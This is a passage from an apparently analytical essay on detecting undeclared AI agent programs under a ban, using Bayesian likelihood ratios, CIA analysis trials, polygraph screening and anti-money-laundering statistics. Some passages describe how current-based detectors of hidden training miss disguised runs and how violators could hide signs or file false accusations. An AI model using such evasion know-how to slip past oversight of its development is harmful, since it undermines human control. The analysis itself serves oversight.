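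Employees' reports could easily be wrong. An engineer who finds a model working alone at night may have found a forbidden agent, or a safety test of how the model behaves unsupervised. Dismissed employees may report out of a grudge, and large rewards could attract dishonest reports as well as honest ones. A company with 10,000 employees will probably produce more mistaken reports than one with 50, even if both obey the law.

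The most useful reports contain details that an inspector can check and a stranger could not guess. Anyone who dislikes the company might say "They are building agents." A report that names eleven software accounts and says they have been running unapproved jobs since March is harder to invent, and an inspector can easily disprove it if it is false.

### Mismatches with what a developer has declared

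A small purchase can be much stronger evidence of an undeclared agent program than a large one. If a company that declares only a translation tool spends $5 million on environments, it may just be ambitious. But a $50,000 purchase of environments in which a model runs a simulated company for a week, with nobody approving its decisions, does not fit a translation tool.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on a single chip. He fitted a detector only to recordings of the chip's current during its declared work, which was serving a model or sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises, and only 0.6% of periods in which the chip was generating text for users. It was therefore about 170 times as likely to flag a period of training as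 one of text generation. However, the model was small, and no operator adjusted the disguises to beat the detector.

Kimpson also found that when idle time was missing from the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of innocent idle time. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every period of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

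Written declarations have the same weaknesses. A careless company that forgets to declare a lawful product will look suspicious when it buys what that product needs. A dishonest company can declare a "general office assistant", which would explain almost any environment it buys. Regulators would have to require specific declarations for mismatches with purchases to be informative.

The table compares a broad and a narrow version of each kind of sign. The ratios are illustrative guesses about declared toolmakers, and another analyst could reasonably halve or double them.

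| Kind of sign | Broad version | Rough ratio | Narrow version | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys practice environments | 2 | Declares only a translation tool but buys environments for long unsupervised tasks | 20 |
| Hiring | Advertises for agent skills | 1.2 | Makes a narrow tool but quietly recruits several specialists in training agents | 4 |
| Computing use | Trains a large model at a site where training is allowed | 1.1 | Trains at a site declared only for serving users | 5 |
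| Product behaviour | Completes tasks of many steps | 1.5 | Far outperforms its underlying model at unsupervised tasks unrelated to its purpose | 8 |
| Informants | Anonymous, general accusation | 2 | First-hand account with details that an inspector can check | 30 |

The narrow computing sign gets only a 5 because a developer might hide the training of an ordinary tool, perhaps to avoid fees or inspections. The developer would be breaking the rules for the site but not running an agent program.

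Narrow signs are also rare. A ratio of 20 for the translation company could mean that 10% of agent programs make such a purchase and 0.5% of comparable toolmakers do. The sign would then miss the other 90% of agent programs, so analysts still need the broad signs. Bayes' rule can combine several broad signs, but their combined weight depends on whether they share a cause.

### Signs that count against a program

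An observation that is more likely if no program exists, such as complete logs in which a person approves each action, has a ratio below 1. If 60% of permitted developers could produce such logs but only 20% of agent programs could, by forging them or running the agents elsewhere, the ratio would be one-third. An analyst who had thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the chance of a program at 25%.

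The strongest evidence of this kind is hard to fake. A polite denial is easy, so guilty and innocent companies will both offer one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a hardware limit that would be harder to get around, in which chips are placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can send text to users but cannot efficiently take part in a large training run spread over many groups. Chips restricted in this way would be evidence against a large secret training run at that site. They would be weaker evidence against agent training, because the group could still generate attempts and send them as text to another site that updates the model.

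The confirmed absence of a sign also has a ratio. In the first example, 10% of agent programs and 55% of permitted developers buy no environments, so the ratio is about 0.18. This is stronger evidence against an agent program than a purchase is for one.

### How the values change

A sign loses value as lawful developers take up the practice behind it, which can happen quickly. Stanford HAI reports that 151 American AI job postings mentioned "agentic AI" in 2024 and 16,541 did in 2025. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), the leading developers were concentrating on giving reinforcement learning more computing power by January 2026, so heavy use of it no longer distinguishes a developer. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected environments to move towards longer tasks, which would also weaken the narrow procurement sign if toolmakers followed.

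A ban could push some values the other way. Once open agent developers had closed or changed their business, fewer lawful companies would buy long unsupervised tasks, so a purchase would be stronger evidence of a violation. Violators would also avoid showing any sign they knew inspectors were watching for. A ratio estimated before the ban could therefore be too high or too low afterward. Analysts should record the date of each estimate and the group of lawful developers it refers to, and expect to revise it at least yearly.

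### Estimating the ratios

With no past violators to study, researchers could choose 20 companies that openly build agents and 20 similar ones that make only tools, then count how many in each group bought environments, hired certain specialists or ran certain jobs. They would not need to know how common agent developers are, because a likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears in one group with how often it appears in the other.

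Samples of this size give only rough estimates. If 18 of the 20 agent companies and 9 of the 20 toolmakers had bought environments, the estimated ratio would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 3.3. The ratio is hardest to measure for the signs that best separate the two groups. If 10 agent companies and no toolmakers showed a sign, the true rate among toolmakers could still be as high as 14%, so the study could not rule out a ratio below 4. Open developers also have no reason to hide, so they would show most signs more often than a secret program would.

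Experts could estimate some of the missing rates, though their estimates would be opinions about something nobody has observed. An interviewer should ask separately how often agent programs show a sign and how often permitted work does. For example, of 100 companies that make only translation tools, how many would buy environments like these in a year? People who consider only agent programs tend to overlook the second rate, and a sign is useful only if the two rates differ. The experts should give ranges, and should answer before they know of a particular suspect. The interviewer should include some questions whose answers can be checked, to see which experts are overconfident.

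A red-team exercise could directly test how well the signs expose a hidden program. Organisers would ask some teams to build a small agent program in secret and others to build a tool, all with realistic budgets and cover stories. Analysts who did not know which was which would then judge the traces. The exercise would measure false alarms as well as detections, though volunteers may hide less carefully than people who face prison. The power studies already do something similar on a small scale, and their results show why it is needed. Kimpson cites a classifier by Rahman and Tajdari that was 98% accurate on ordinary work but caught only 43% of training under one disguise it had not seen before.

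As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published measured likelihood ratios for distinguishing agent programs from permitted work. The closest figures are the detection and false-alarm rates from the studies of power and current, but those are for distinguishing training from other uses of chips. For purchases, job offers, product behaviour and informants, analysts would have to start with guesses like those in the table.

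## Adding signs together with Bayes' rule

Once analysts have a likelihood ratio for each sign, even a guessed one, they can combine the ratios by multiplying them. The law of probability behind this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

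posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds take the new sign into account. When a second sign arrives, the posterior odds from the first become the new prior odds, so for several signs the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × …

### Weight of evidence

The British mathematician Alan Turing used this rule against German ciphers in the Second World War. His account of the method, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), stayed secret for decades. A cipher problem could involve thousands of ratios, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying the ratios. He measured them in decibans, where a ratio's value is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, a ratio of 1 is 0, and ratios below 1 are negative.

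I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, made "weight of evidence" the standard name for the logarithm of the ratio. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, the philosopher Charles Peirce had already used the phrase in 1878, but Turing did not know this. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

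A deciban corresponds to a ratio of about 5 to 4. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. By that standard, a ratio of 1.1, the guess for a large training run at a site where training is allowed, is too small to notice.

### Five signs at one company

Suppose an agency is watching a company that declares only a tool for translating contracts. The company has bought practice environments, advertised for engineers who have trained agents, and used more computing than its declared product seems to need. The tool can also complete long office tasks unrelated to translation. A former employee reports that a team on another floor is building agents. The table starts from a prior of 1% and uses illustrative ratios, most of which lie between the earlier guesses for broad and narrow signs.

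| Sign | Ratio | Decibans | Probability of a program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | −20.0 | 1% |
| Environment purchases | 2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Hiring | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Unexplained computing | 3 | 4.8 | 8% |
| Product behaviour | 2 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Informant | 8 | 9.0 | 59% |

The five ratios multiply to 144, so odds of 1 to 99 become 144 to 99, and the probability is 144 out of 243, or about 59%. Of 100 companies that looked like this one, about 59 would have an agent program and 41 would not.

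The informant's report seems to make nearly all the difference partly because it came last. If the former employee had come forward first, the report would have raised the probability only from 1% to about 7%. The final probability is the same in any order. The report contributes 9 of the 21.6 decibans, and the other four signs, which would hardly interest anyone individually, together contribute 12.6.

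The choice of prior matters about as much as all the signs together. The same five signs would give a probability of about 13% if only 1 organisation in 1,000 had a program, and 94% if 1 in 10 did. Without the informant, the figures would be about 2% and 67%. How high the probability should be before anyone acts depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

Turing also had to guess his priors, and he sometimes built them from smaller guesses. In one example, three intercepted messages all had V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, and he wanted to know whether this was a rule of the cipher. He guessed the chance that a cipher would fix two neighbouring letters (1 in 500), the chance that they would be the 17th and 18th (1 in 15), and the chance that they would be V and G (1 in 676). Multiplying these gives a prior of about 1 in 5 million. An analyst could likewise guess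 that 1 in 5 watched organisations is able to run an agent program and that 1 in 20 of those is willing to break the law, which gives a prior of 1%. The parts are still guesses, but colleagues can challenge them separately.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. If analysts already knew whether the company had an agent program, learning that it had hired agent specialists should not change their estimate of the chance that it bought environments. The signs should still be correlated overall, because a program would tend to cause all of them. But other shared causes can violate the independence assumption. For example, a toolmaker that has just raised a lot of money may hire engineers, buy environments and rent chips in the same month. If something like that happened at the translation company, 59% is probably too high.

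### Discounting a doubtful source

The informant's ratio of 8 assumes that the former employee is honest and was in a position to know. Suppose analysts see only an even chance of this, and think that otherwise the former employee would have made the same accusation whether or not a program existed, which gives the report a ratio of 1. The simplest discount is to average the two ratios, weighting each by its probability. Half of 8 plus half of 1 is 4.5, which lowers the probability of a program from 59% to 45%. This applies a theorem about weighted averages of ratios, and Good credits Turing with noticing a special case of it.

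The simple average is exact only if worthless sources make the accusation as often as reliable sources make it by mistake. Suppose that a reliable employee would report agents at 40% of companies that have them and, by mistake, at 5% of companies that don't, which gives the ratio of 8. A resentful employee might make the accusation 20% of the time in either case. If the source is equally likely to be either kind of employee, the chance of a report is 30% when there is a program and 12.5% when there is not. The ratio is then only 2.4, and the probability of a program is 30%. Analysts therefore need to estimate both how common worthless sources are and how often they make accusations.

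In *A Theorem for Prediction*, CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick describes a different discount that the agency tried in 1967. For reports that might be pure invention, he and his colleagues raised the ratio to the power of the source's reliability, so a report from a source rated 50% reliable kept half of its decibans. This would reduce the informant's ratio from 8 to 2.8. The two methods hardly differ for weak evidence, but a ratio of 30 would fall to 15.5 with averaging and to 5.5 with the CIA's formula. Averaging follows from the laws of probability if its assumptions hold, whereas Zlotnick justified the exponent only by analogy with an experiment on drawing poker chips.

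Zlotnick's warning about reliability ratings is more useful than his formula. He warned that analysts must rate a source on its record and access, without considering whether they believe the story. An analyst who distrusts the former employee because the company seems respectable has counted the low prior twice. Zlotnick was thinking of Cuban refugees who claimed, before the missile crisis of 1962, to have seen Soviet missiles. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 such reports, and aerial photographs had confirmed none. His solution was to set aside whether a particular report was true and ask how much more likely unverified stories of this sort would be if missiles were coming than if they were not. An AI agency could make the same estimate for accusations against companies, and make it more accurately if it counted the accusations against companies it later cleared.

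### The CIA's trials

The CIA became interested in Bayes' rule partly because of experiments at the University of Michigan, in which people drew weaker conclusions than their own judgments implied. Participants read an invented series of events that might lead to war and gave a likelihood ratio for each event. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically put the odds at 2 to 1. If people are better at judging single items than at combining them, it makes sense to have a machine combine them.

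In 1967 CIA analysts went back over the evidence from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They sorted it into separate events and gave each event a likelihood ratio and, where necessary, a reliability rating. For example, Cuban sources had hinted that the island would soon resemble NATO's bases around the Soviet Union. The analysts judged such hints 1.5 times as likely if strategic missiles were coming as if they were not, and rated their reliability at 0.5.

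The analysts set the odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending the missiles. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, in line with the official estimate at the time, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. An American aircraft photographed the missiles on October 14. The result is less impressive than it looks because the analysts already knew how the crisis had ended.

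The replay also suggests that the total of 144 for the translation company is too high. Nine months of massive intelligence collection on Cuba multiplied the odds by only 10, because the many reports concerned relatively few distinct events. The starting odds therefore still strongly affected the result. Zlotnick thought that analysts in this position might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. Two analysts could agree on that shift for the translation company even if their different priors led one to a probability of 13% and the other to 94%.

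The next trial avoided hindsight. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts from six CIA offices followed the question through September. Their initial estimates of the probability ranged from 20% to 85%.

Each week the analysts made a new estimate by intuition. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the Soviet army not calling up reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated the probability that each event had really happened, and how likely it would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. The organisers used Bayes' rule to calculate a second estimate from these answers, and that estimate became the prior for the following week.

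No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate had always been lower than the intuitive one, and therefore closer to the truth. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, it had always been higher. This is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowered the estimates would have done well in a month without an attack.

Fisk valued the method mainly as a record of how analysts weighed the evidence, and did not say that it forecast better. Before the trial, analysts who disagreed would accuse each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The written estimates showed that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. A manager could then ask them both to explain.

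Between 1974 and 1976 the CIA's Office of Political Research issued regular Bayesian reports on possible wars in Vietnam, in the Middle East and between China and the Soviet Union. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an analyst sees a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely otherwise. The ratio of these two likelihoods is about 1.24, or roughly one deciban, which raises the probability that Israel is planning an attack to 12%.

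Readers liked the reports, but the method remained a supplement to ordinary analysis. Collecting the items, scoring them and printing the charts took so long that each report was at least three days old when it arrived, too slow for a crisis. A few analysts needed constant retraining in probability. Others sometimes manipulated their scores when they disliked where the result was heading, so the office took their names off the Bayesian charts and gave them a separate chart for their hunches. The method also worked only for questions with a few clearly separate answers.

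The CIA also had little proof that the method worked. Schweitzer's reports correctly indicated that there would be no war, but a forecast of no war is usually right. Zlotnick had explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1970) that next week usually looks much like this week, so researchers would need a very large number of live tests to collect enough surprises to judge the method. Many of the decade's other reforms also lapsed. Marchio argues in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that American agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq War.

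An agency looking for agent programs would have some advantages. A delay of three days matters less when a program may run for months, and software could now do most of the clerical work. Inspections would settle some cases, so analysts could learn whether their estimates had been right. They would learn much less about companies that nobody inspected.

The CIA's trials exposed two further problems that would also affect the search for undeclared AI programs. The first is that old evidence loses value when the hypothesis concerns the present. For example, a group of specialists who joined a company three years ago may have left since, or finished a project that was legal at the time. Schweitzer's office dealt with this by regularly recalculating the probabilities using only evidence from a fixed recent period.

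The other problem is that some events influence what the suspect does instead of resulting from it. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, presumably hoping to make missiles less likely. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might have counted the warnings as a sign of missiles, since a president is more likely to issue them when missiles are on the way. New prison sentences for building agents would raise the same problem. Zlotnick advised analysts to ask directly what the odds would be after such an event if they had been even before it.

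### Invented numbers

One objection is that the ratios are guesses. Zlotnick reported that critics at the CIA expected analysts to disagree about the exact figures and thought that people who work with words would struggle to produce them. The objection matters because errors in the ratios multiply along with the ratios. For the translation company, the probability of a program would be about 4% if each true ratio were half what the analysts guessed, and 98% if each were double. Errors in different directions would partly cancel. If the errors were unrelated and typically about a factor of two, the probability would usually fall between 24% and 87%.

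Zlotnick replied that analysts who refuse to state numbers are still using them. An official who reads a file and decides whether to order a search has judged whether the signs outweigh the innocent explanations. If two officials disagree about how much an informant's word is worth, the disagreement is just as serious when they haven't written down their estimates, and it is harder to resolve. Zlotnick also pointed out that people have always put numbers on their doubts when they bet.

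This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it does not make them accurate. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do. One difference is that forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Schweitzer warned that readers tend to treat a number as more precise than it is, so a bare "59%" could mislead an official more than "quite possibly" would.

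Zlotnick recommended repeating the calculation with several sets of ratios. If most reasonable sets give a similar answer, analysts can have more confidence in it. If the answer depends on one ratio, they know which fact to investigate. For the translation company, they might interview the former employee again, since halving only the ratio for the employee's account would lower the probability from 59% to 42%.

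### Missing explanations

Bayes' rule can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Turing guessed a prior and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that the letters were always V and G rather than completely random. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it considered only those two possibilities. The letters might have been V and G only on that day, or they might have stood for a common pair such as TH. He concluded that one must always allow for theories that nobody has suggested yet.

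For the translation company, the missing theory might be a secret tool. Suppose that 1% of watched organisations have an agent program, 5% are hiding a new tool from their competitors, and 94% do only ordinary permitted work. A hidden tool might explain the environments, the hiring and the computing just as well as an agent program would. An employee who noticed the secrecy might also mistake the tool for an agent. Compared with ordinary work, the ratios for a hidden tool might therefore be 2, 1.5, 3, 1 and 4, which multiply to 36. To find the new probabilities, analysts multiply each hypothesis's starting share by its combined ratio:

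| Hypothesis | Starting share | Combined ratio | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | 1 | 144 | 144 | 34% |
| Hidden tool | 5 | 36 | 180 | 43% |
| Ordinary permitted work | 94 | 1 | 94 | 22% |

The signs still show that something unusual is probably happening, but an agent program is no longer the most likely explanation. An investigator should now look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations in the first two rows, such as whether a person approves each task, because more evidence of secrecy would hardly help.

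Zlotnick described the same effect in military warning. When a large country has been threatening a small one for weeks, troops moving to the border are weaker evidence of an invasion than they seem. By then the only plausible peaceful explanation is that the large country wants to frighten its neighbour, and it would move troops for that too. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, although the movement will look decisive to anyone who reads the file after an invasion.

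### Selected evidence

The evidence that reaches an analyst is rarely a fair sample, because collectors look harder at companies already under suspicion and report discoveries more often than they report finding nothing.

Turing noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a hypothesis must average exactly 1 over cases in which the hypothesis is false, and this can reveal the bias. Good recommended using this property to check calculations. In the earlier illustration, 45% of permitted developers buy practice environments, for a ratio of 2, and the other 55% do not, for a ratio of about 0.18. The average is 0.9 plus 0.1, or 1. Now suppose that collectors report purchases but never their absence, so analysts leave the odds unchanged when there is no purchase. The average for innocent companies rises to 1.45. With five independent signs of this kind, an innocent company's odds would rise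 more than sixfold on average, even if every report was true and every ratio correct.

Schweitzer and his colleagues sometimes dealt with this by adding an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur and be seen. For the translation company, analysts would have to find out what else the investigators had looked for. If the investigators had checked 30 possible signs and found five, the analysts would also need to include the 25 absences in the calculation.

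## False alarms when most suspects are innocent

The translation company was a single suspect with five signs against it. An agency enforcing a ban might instead apply the same test to every organisation capable of building agents. Suppose there are 300 such organisations, 3 of them have undeclared programs, and the test flags 90% of programs. On average it catches 2.7 of the 3. The chance that a flagged organisation has a program then depends mostly on how many of the 297 innocent organisations the test also flags.

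| Share of innocent organisations flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 10% | 30 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 60% | 178 | 2.7 | 1.5% |

The bottom row is plausible because most developers train tool-using models, and a test triggered by such training would flag most of them. An alarm would then raise the probability of an undeclared program only from 1% to 1.5%.

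Catching more programs would hardly improve these figures. If the test in the middle row caught all 3 programs, the share of true alarms would rise from 8% to 9%, while halving its false-alarm rate would raise the share to 15%. The false-alarm rate has a larger effect because there are 99 innocent organisations for every program, so each extra percentage point adds about three innocent names to the list.

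Only very strong evidence avoids this problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the example of a DNA match, which can have a likelihood ratio of around a trillion, enough to outweigh prior odds of one in a million. The highest ratio guessed earlier for a sign of an agent program was 30, which would raise a prior probability of 1% to only 23%.

### Spies and intruders

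The US Department of Energy used polygraphs, one of the methods on Scher's list, to look for spies in its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated how well such screening could work. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it to fail only 39 loyal employees, it would catch 2 spies and miss the other 8.

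The stricter standard of proof would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. The council called the choice between the two settings unacceptable and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

It also predicted that polygraphs would work worse in screening than in investigating a known incident, because screening questions have to be general. An employee knows whether he took a particular file home yesterday, but he may not know whether some conversation years ago counts as revealing secrets. An inspector who asked engineers whether they had ever worked on an agent would have the same difficulty, because the definition of an agent is so blurred. The inspector would do better to ask who approved the jobs that a named account ran last Tuesday.

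Computer security has an even lower base rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 innocent record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share to 58%. By the same formula, if the detector still caught every intrusion but its false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the share would fall to 17%.

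Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people would put up with. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the 300-organisation example, well over half the alarms from a test that flags 10% of innocents would be false.

### Reports of suspected money laundering

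Financial monitoring is a closer comparison, because it also searches ordinary commerce for crime. American banks and other financial businesses must file suspicious activity reports on transactions that might involve money laundering or other offences. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects these reports, counted 4.8 million for the year in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

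The 19 large banks surveyed in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports.

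German figures also show many cases being dropped. According to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a legal commentary on the official statistics, Germany's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports in 2025 and passed 67,024 analyses to other authorities. Prosecutors sent back 41,743 outcomes, about 96% of them discontinued cases. Some of those cases presumably involved guilty people whom prosecutors could not convict. The unit says its intelligence often helps with investigations of the underlying crimes, although its report has no solid data on how often.

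The reports seem to be more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. According to FinCEN, a financial business had filed at least one report on the main subject in 88.6% of the criminal cases the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, cites this gap to argue that police could get the records by warrant once they had a suspect. He wants to abolish the system, and his figure of 275 is an estimate for the tax authority alone. FinCEN also counts 2,795 FBI convictions of people tied to reports, but it doesn't count how many of those cases began with a report. Similarly, records of chip sales would probably help an AI agency check a company that an informant had named more than they would help it discover one.

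American financial businesses must also report cash transactions above $10,000, however innocent they look. The government set that limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, calculates that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main search portal to look at about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. A fixed limit on AI chips, like the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents, could become outdated much faster as chips improve and more ordinary businesses buy them.

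### Copying the system for AI

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short online proposal, would apply anti-money-laundering (AML) methods to AI. It would gather eight kinds of public information: company records, hardware purchases, shipping, construction, electricity, hiring, satellite images and water use. Software would link them into a network and look for hidden data centers and large training runs. The author describes the idea as very raw and took the data sources from a chatbot.

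Linking the records makes sense, but the proposal does not discuss false alarms, which depend on how the system combines its flags. If each of the eight kinds of information independently flagged 10% of innocent organisations, and one flag were enough for an alarm, the system would raise false alarms about 57% of them. Requiring three flags would reduce this to about 4%, or 11 of the 297. But the flags would not be independent, because one lawful new data center could easily raise the flags for construction, electricity, satellite images and water at once.

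An AI agency would also find it harder to define what it was looking for. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that even in finance, there is often no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance. Swiss financial businesses could not identify the underlying crime in 29% of the reports they filed in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of MROS, the Swiss office that receives the reports. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many American reports described conduct that was "unusual but otherwise lawful", a description that would also fit much of the AI industry.

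The agency would also be slow to learn from its mistakes. At the end of 2025, MROS, Switzerland's money laundering reporting office, knew the status of proceedings in only half of the cases it had sent to prosecutors between 2020 and 2023. An AI agency would start with no convictions to learn from.

Its one large advantage would be that, with only a few hundred organisations, analysts could read every file. The proposal therefore seems worth developing for the large data centers its author had in mind. It would be much less useful against an agent program that runs on a few dozen chips and needs no new building.

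### What a false alarm costs

The most visible burden is time. *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, in Consumer Finance Monitor, cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times the government's estimate. At that rate, the reports filed in the United States each year would take about 100 million hours.

Besides losing time, an AI company that is falsely suspected might have to clear itself by showing inspectors its training methods, practice environments and customers' data, any of which could reach a competitor or a foreign government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. An innocent company therefore has a good reason to resist an inspection, even though resisting will make it look guilty.

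Repeated false accusations would also make employees and suppliers, who are among the agency's best sources, less willing to help. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale in security organisations and drive away people with scarce skills. However, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found surprisingly high acceptance of false positives among air passengers asked about imagined screening systems, though a company that stands to lose its trade secrets may be less tolerant of them.

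Inspectors may also lose patience after twenty visits that found only lawful tools, and rush the twenty-first. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A violator could also cause false alarms deliberately, for example by sending anonymous accusations against its competitors.

### Screening in stages

An alarm can prompt further investigation instead of an accusation. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests because they have a more accurate follow-up test, which is usually more invasive or expensive. Polygraph examiners have no such follow-up, so the council advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. An AI agency would be better placed because it could check logs and carry out inspections.

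In the example below, the first two stages each catch 90% of the remaining programs and wrongly flag 10% of the remaining innocent organisations. The inspection also catches 90%, but wrongly flags only 1%.

| After this stage | Programs still suspected | Innocent organisations still suspected | Chance that a suspect has a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening yet | 3 | 297 | 1% |
| Public records and purchases | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
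| Questions to suppliers and cloud companies | 2.4 | 3 | 45% |
| On-site inspection | 2.2 | 0.03 | 99% |

If the three checks cost $1,000, $20,000 and $500,000 per organisation, the whole process would cost about $3.6 million, compared with $150 million for inspecting every organisation. Inspectors would visit about 3 innocent organisations instead of 297.

But each stage also misses some programs, and together they miss 27%. The cheap first stage should therefore be lenient. If it flagged 30% of innocent organisations to catch 98% of programs, the whole process would miss only 21% of programs, and inspectors would visit about 9 innocent organisations. The stages must also err for different reasons, but a lawful developer of tool-using models may look suspicious both to its cloud provider and in its purchase records. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining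 screening methods like this, but found no serious studies of it.

The Swiss office already works in stages. In 2025 it received 21,087 reports, and it produced 1,375 cases for prosecutors from these and some older reports. It also sent financial businesses 1,096 requests for more information. It does not question the suspects themselves. An AI agency could likewise ask a cloud company about a customer before approaching the customer, so an innocent customer might never learn it was a suspect. Inspecting a site abroad would require a formal request, which is harder to keep secret.

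### Where to set the threshold

A simple formula gives the probability at which the agency should act. Let *p* be the probability of a program, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent organisation, and *M* the loss from leaving a real program alone when action would have stopped it. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when:

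*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For example, a needless inspection might cost $2 million, including the inspectors' time, the disruption and the risk to trade secrets, while a missed program might do $100 million of harm. The threshold is then 2 divided by 102, or about 2%. An alarm from the test that flags 10% of innocents would justify an inspection, because 8% of its alarms are true, but an alarm from the test that flags 60% would not.

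Each action needs its own threshold. Closing an innocent company might cost $300 million, which would put the threshold for closure at 75%. The translation company, at 59%, therefore warrants an inspection but not closure.

The dollar figures are guesses, and the National Research Council thought that some costs of screening were impossible to quantify. But the formula is still useful in reverse, to work out from an agency's threshold how it weighs the two errors. An agency that inspects once the probability of a program reaches 2% is treating a missed program as about 49 times as bad as a wasted inspection, and its critics can dispute that ratio.

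### Narrower groups

Applying the test to a group in which programs are more common also makes its alarms more reliable. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-written essays that has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only about 16% of its alarms are true when about 1% of the essays are AI-written, but 95% are true when half of the essays are.

Suppose that only 40 of the 300 organisations have both the computing capacity and the engineers for an agent program, and that all 3 programs are among them. The base rate in this group is 7.5%. If a test flags 10% of innocent organisations, 42% of its alarms in this group would be correct, compared with 8% across all 300.

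This overstates the benefit, because the most capable organisations also do the most lawful work that resembles agent development. If the test flagged 30% of the innocent organisations in this group, only 20% of its alarms would be true. Analysts should therefore estimate the false-alarm rate again for each group they choose. They must also avoid counting a sign twice, as they would if they put a company in the group because it owns many chips and then treated the chips as further evidence. A small rogue group with rented servers might not be among the 40.

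### If one miss could be a catastrophe

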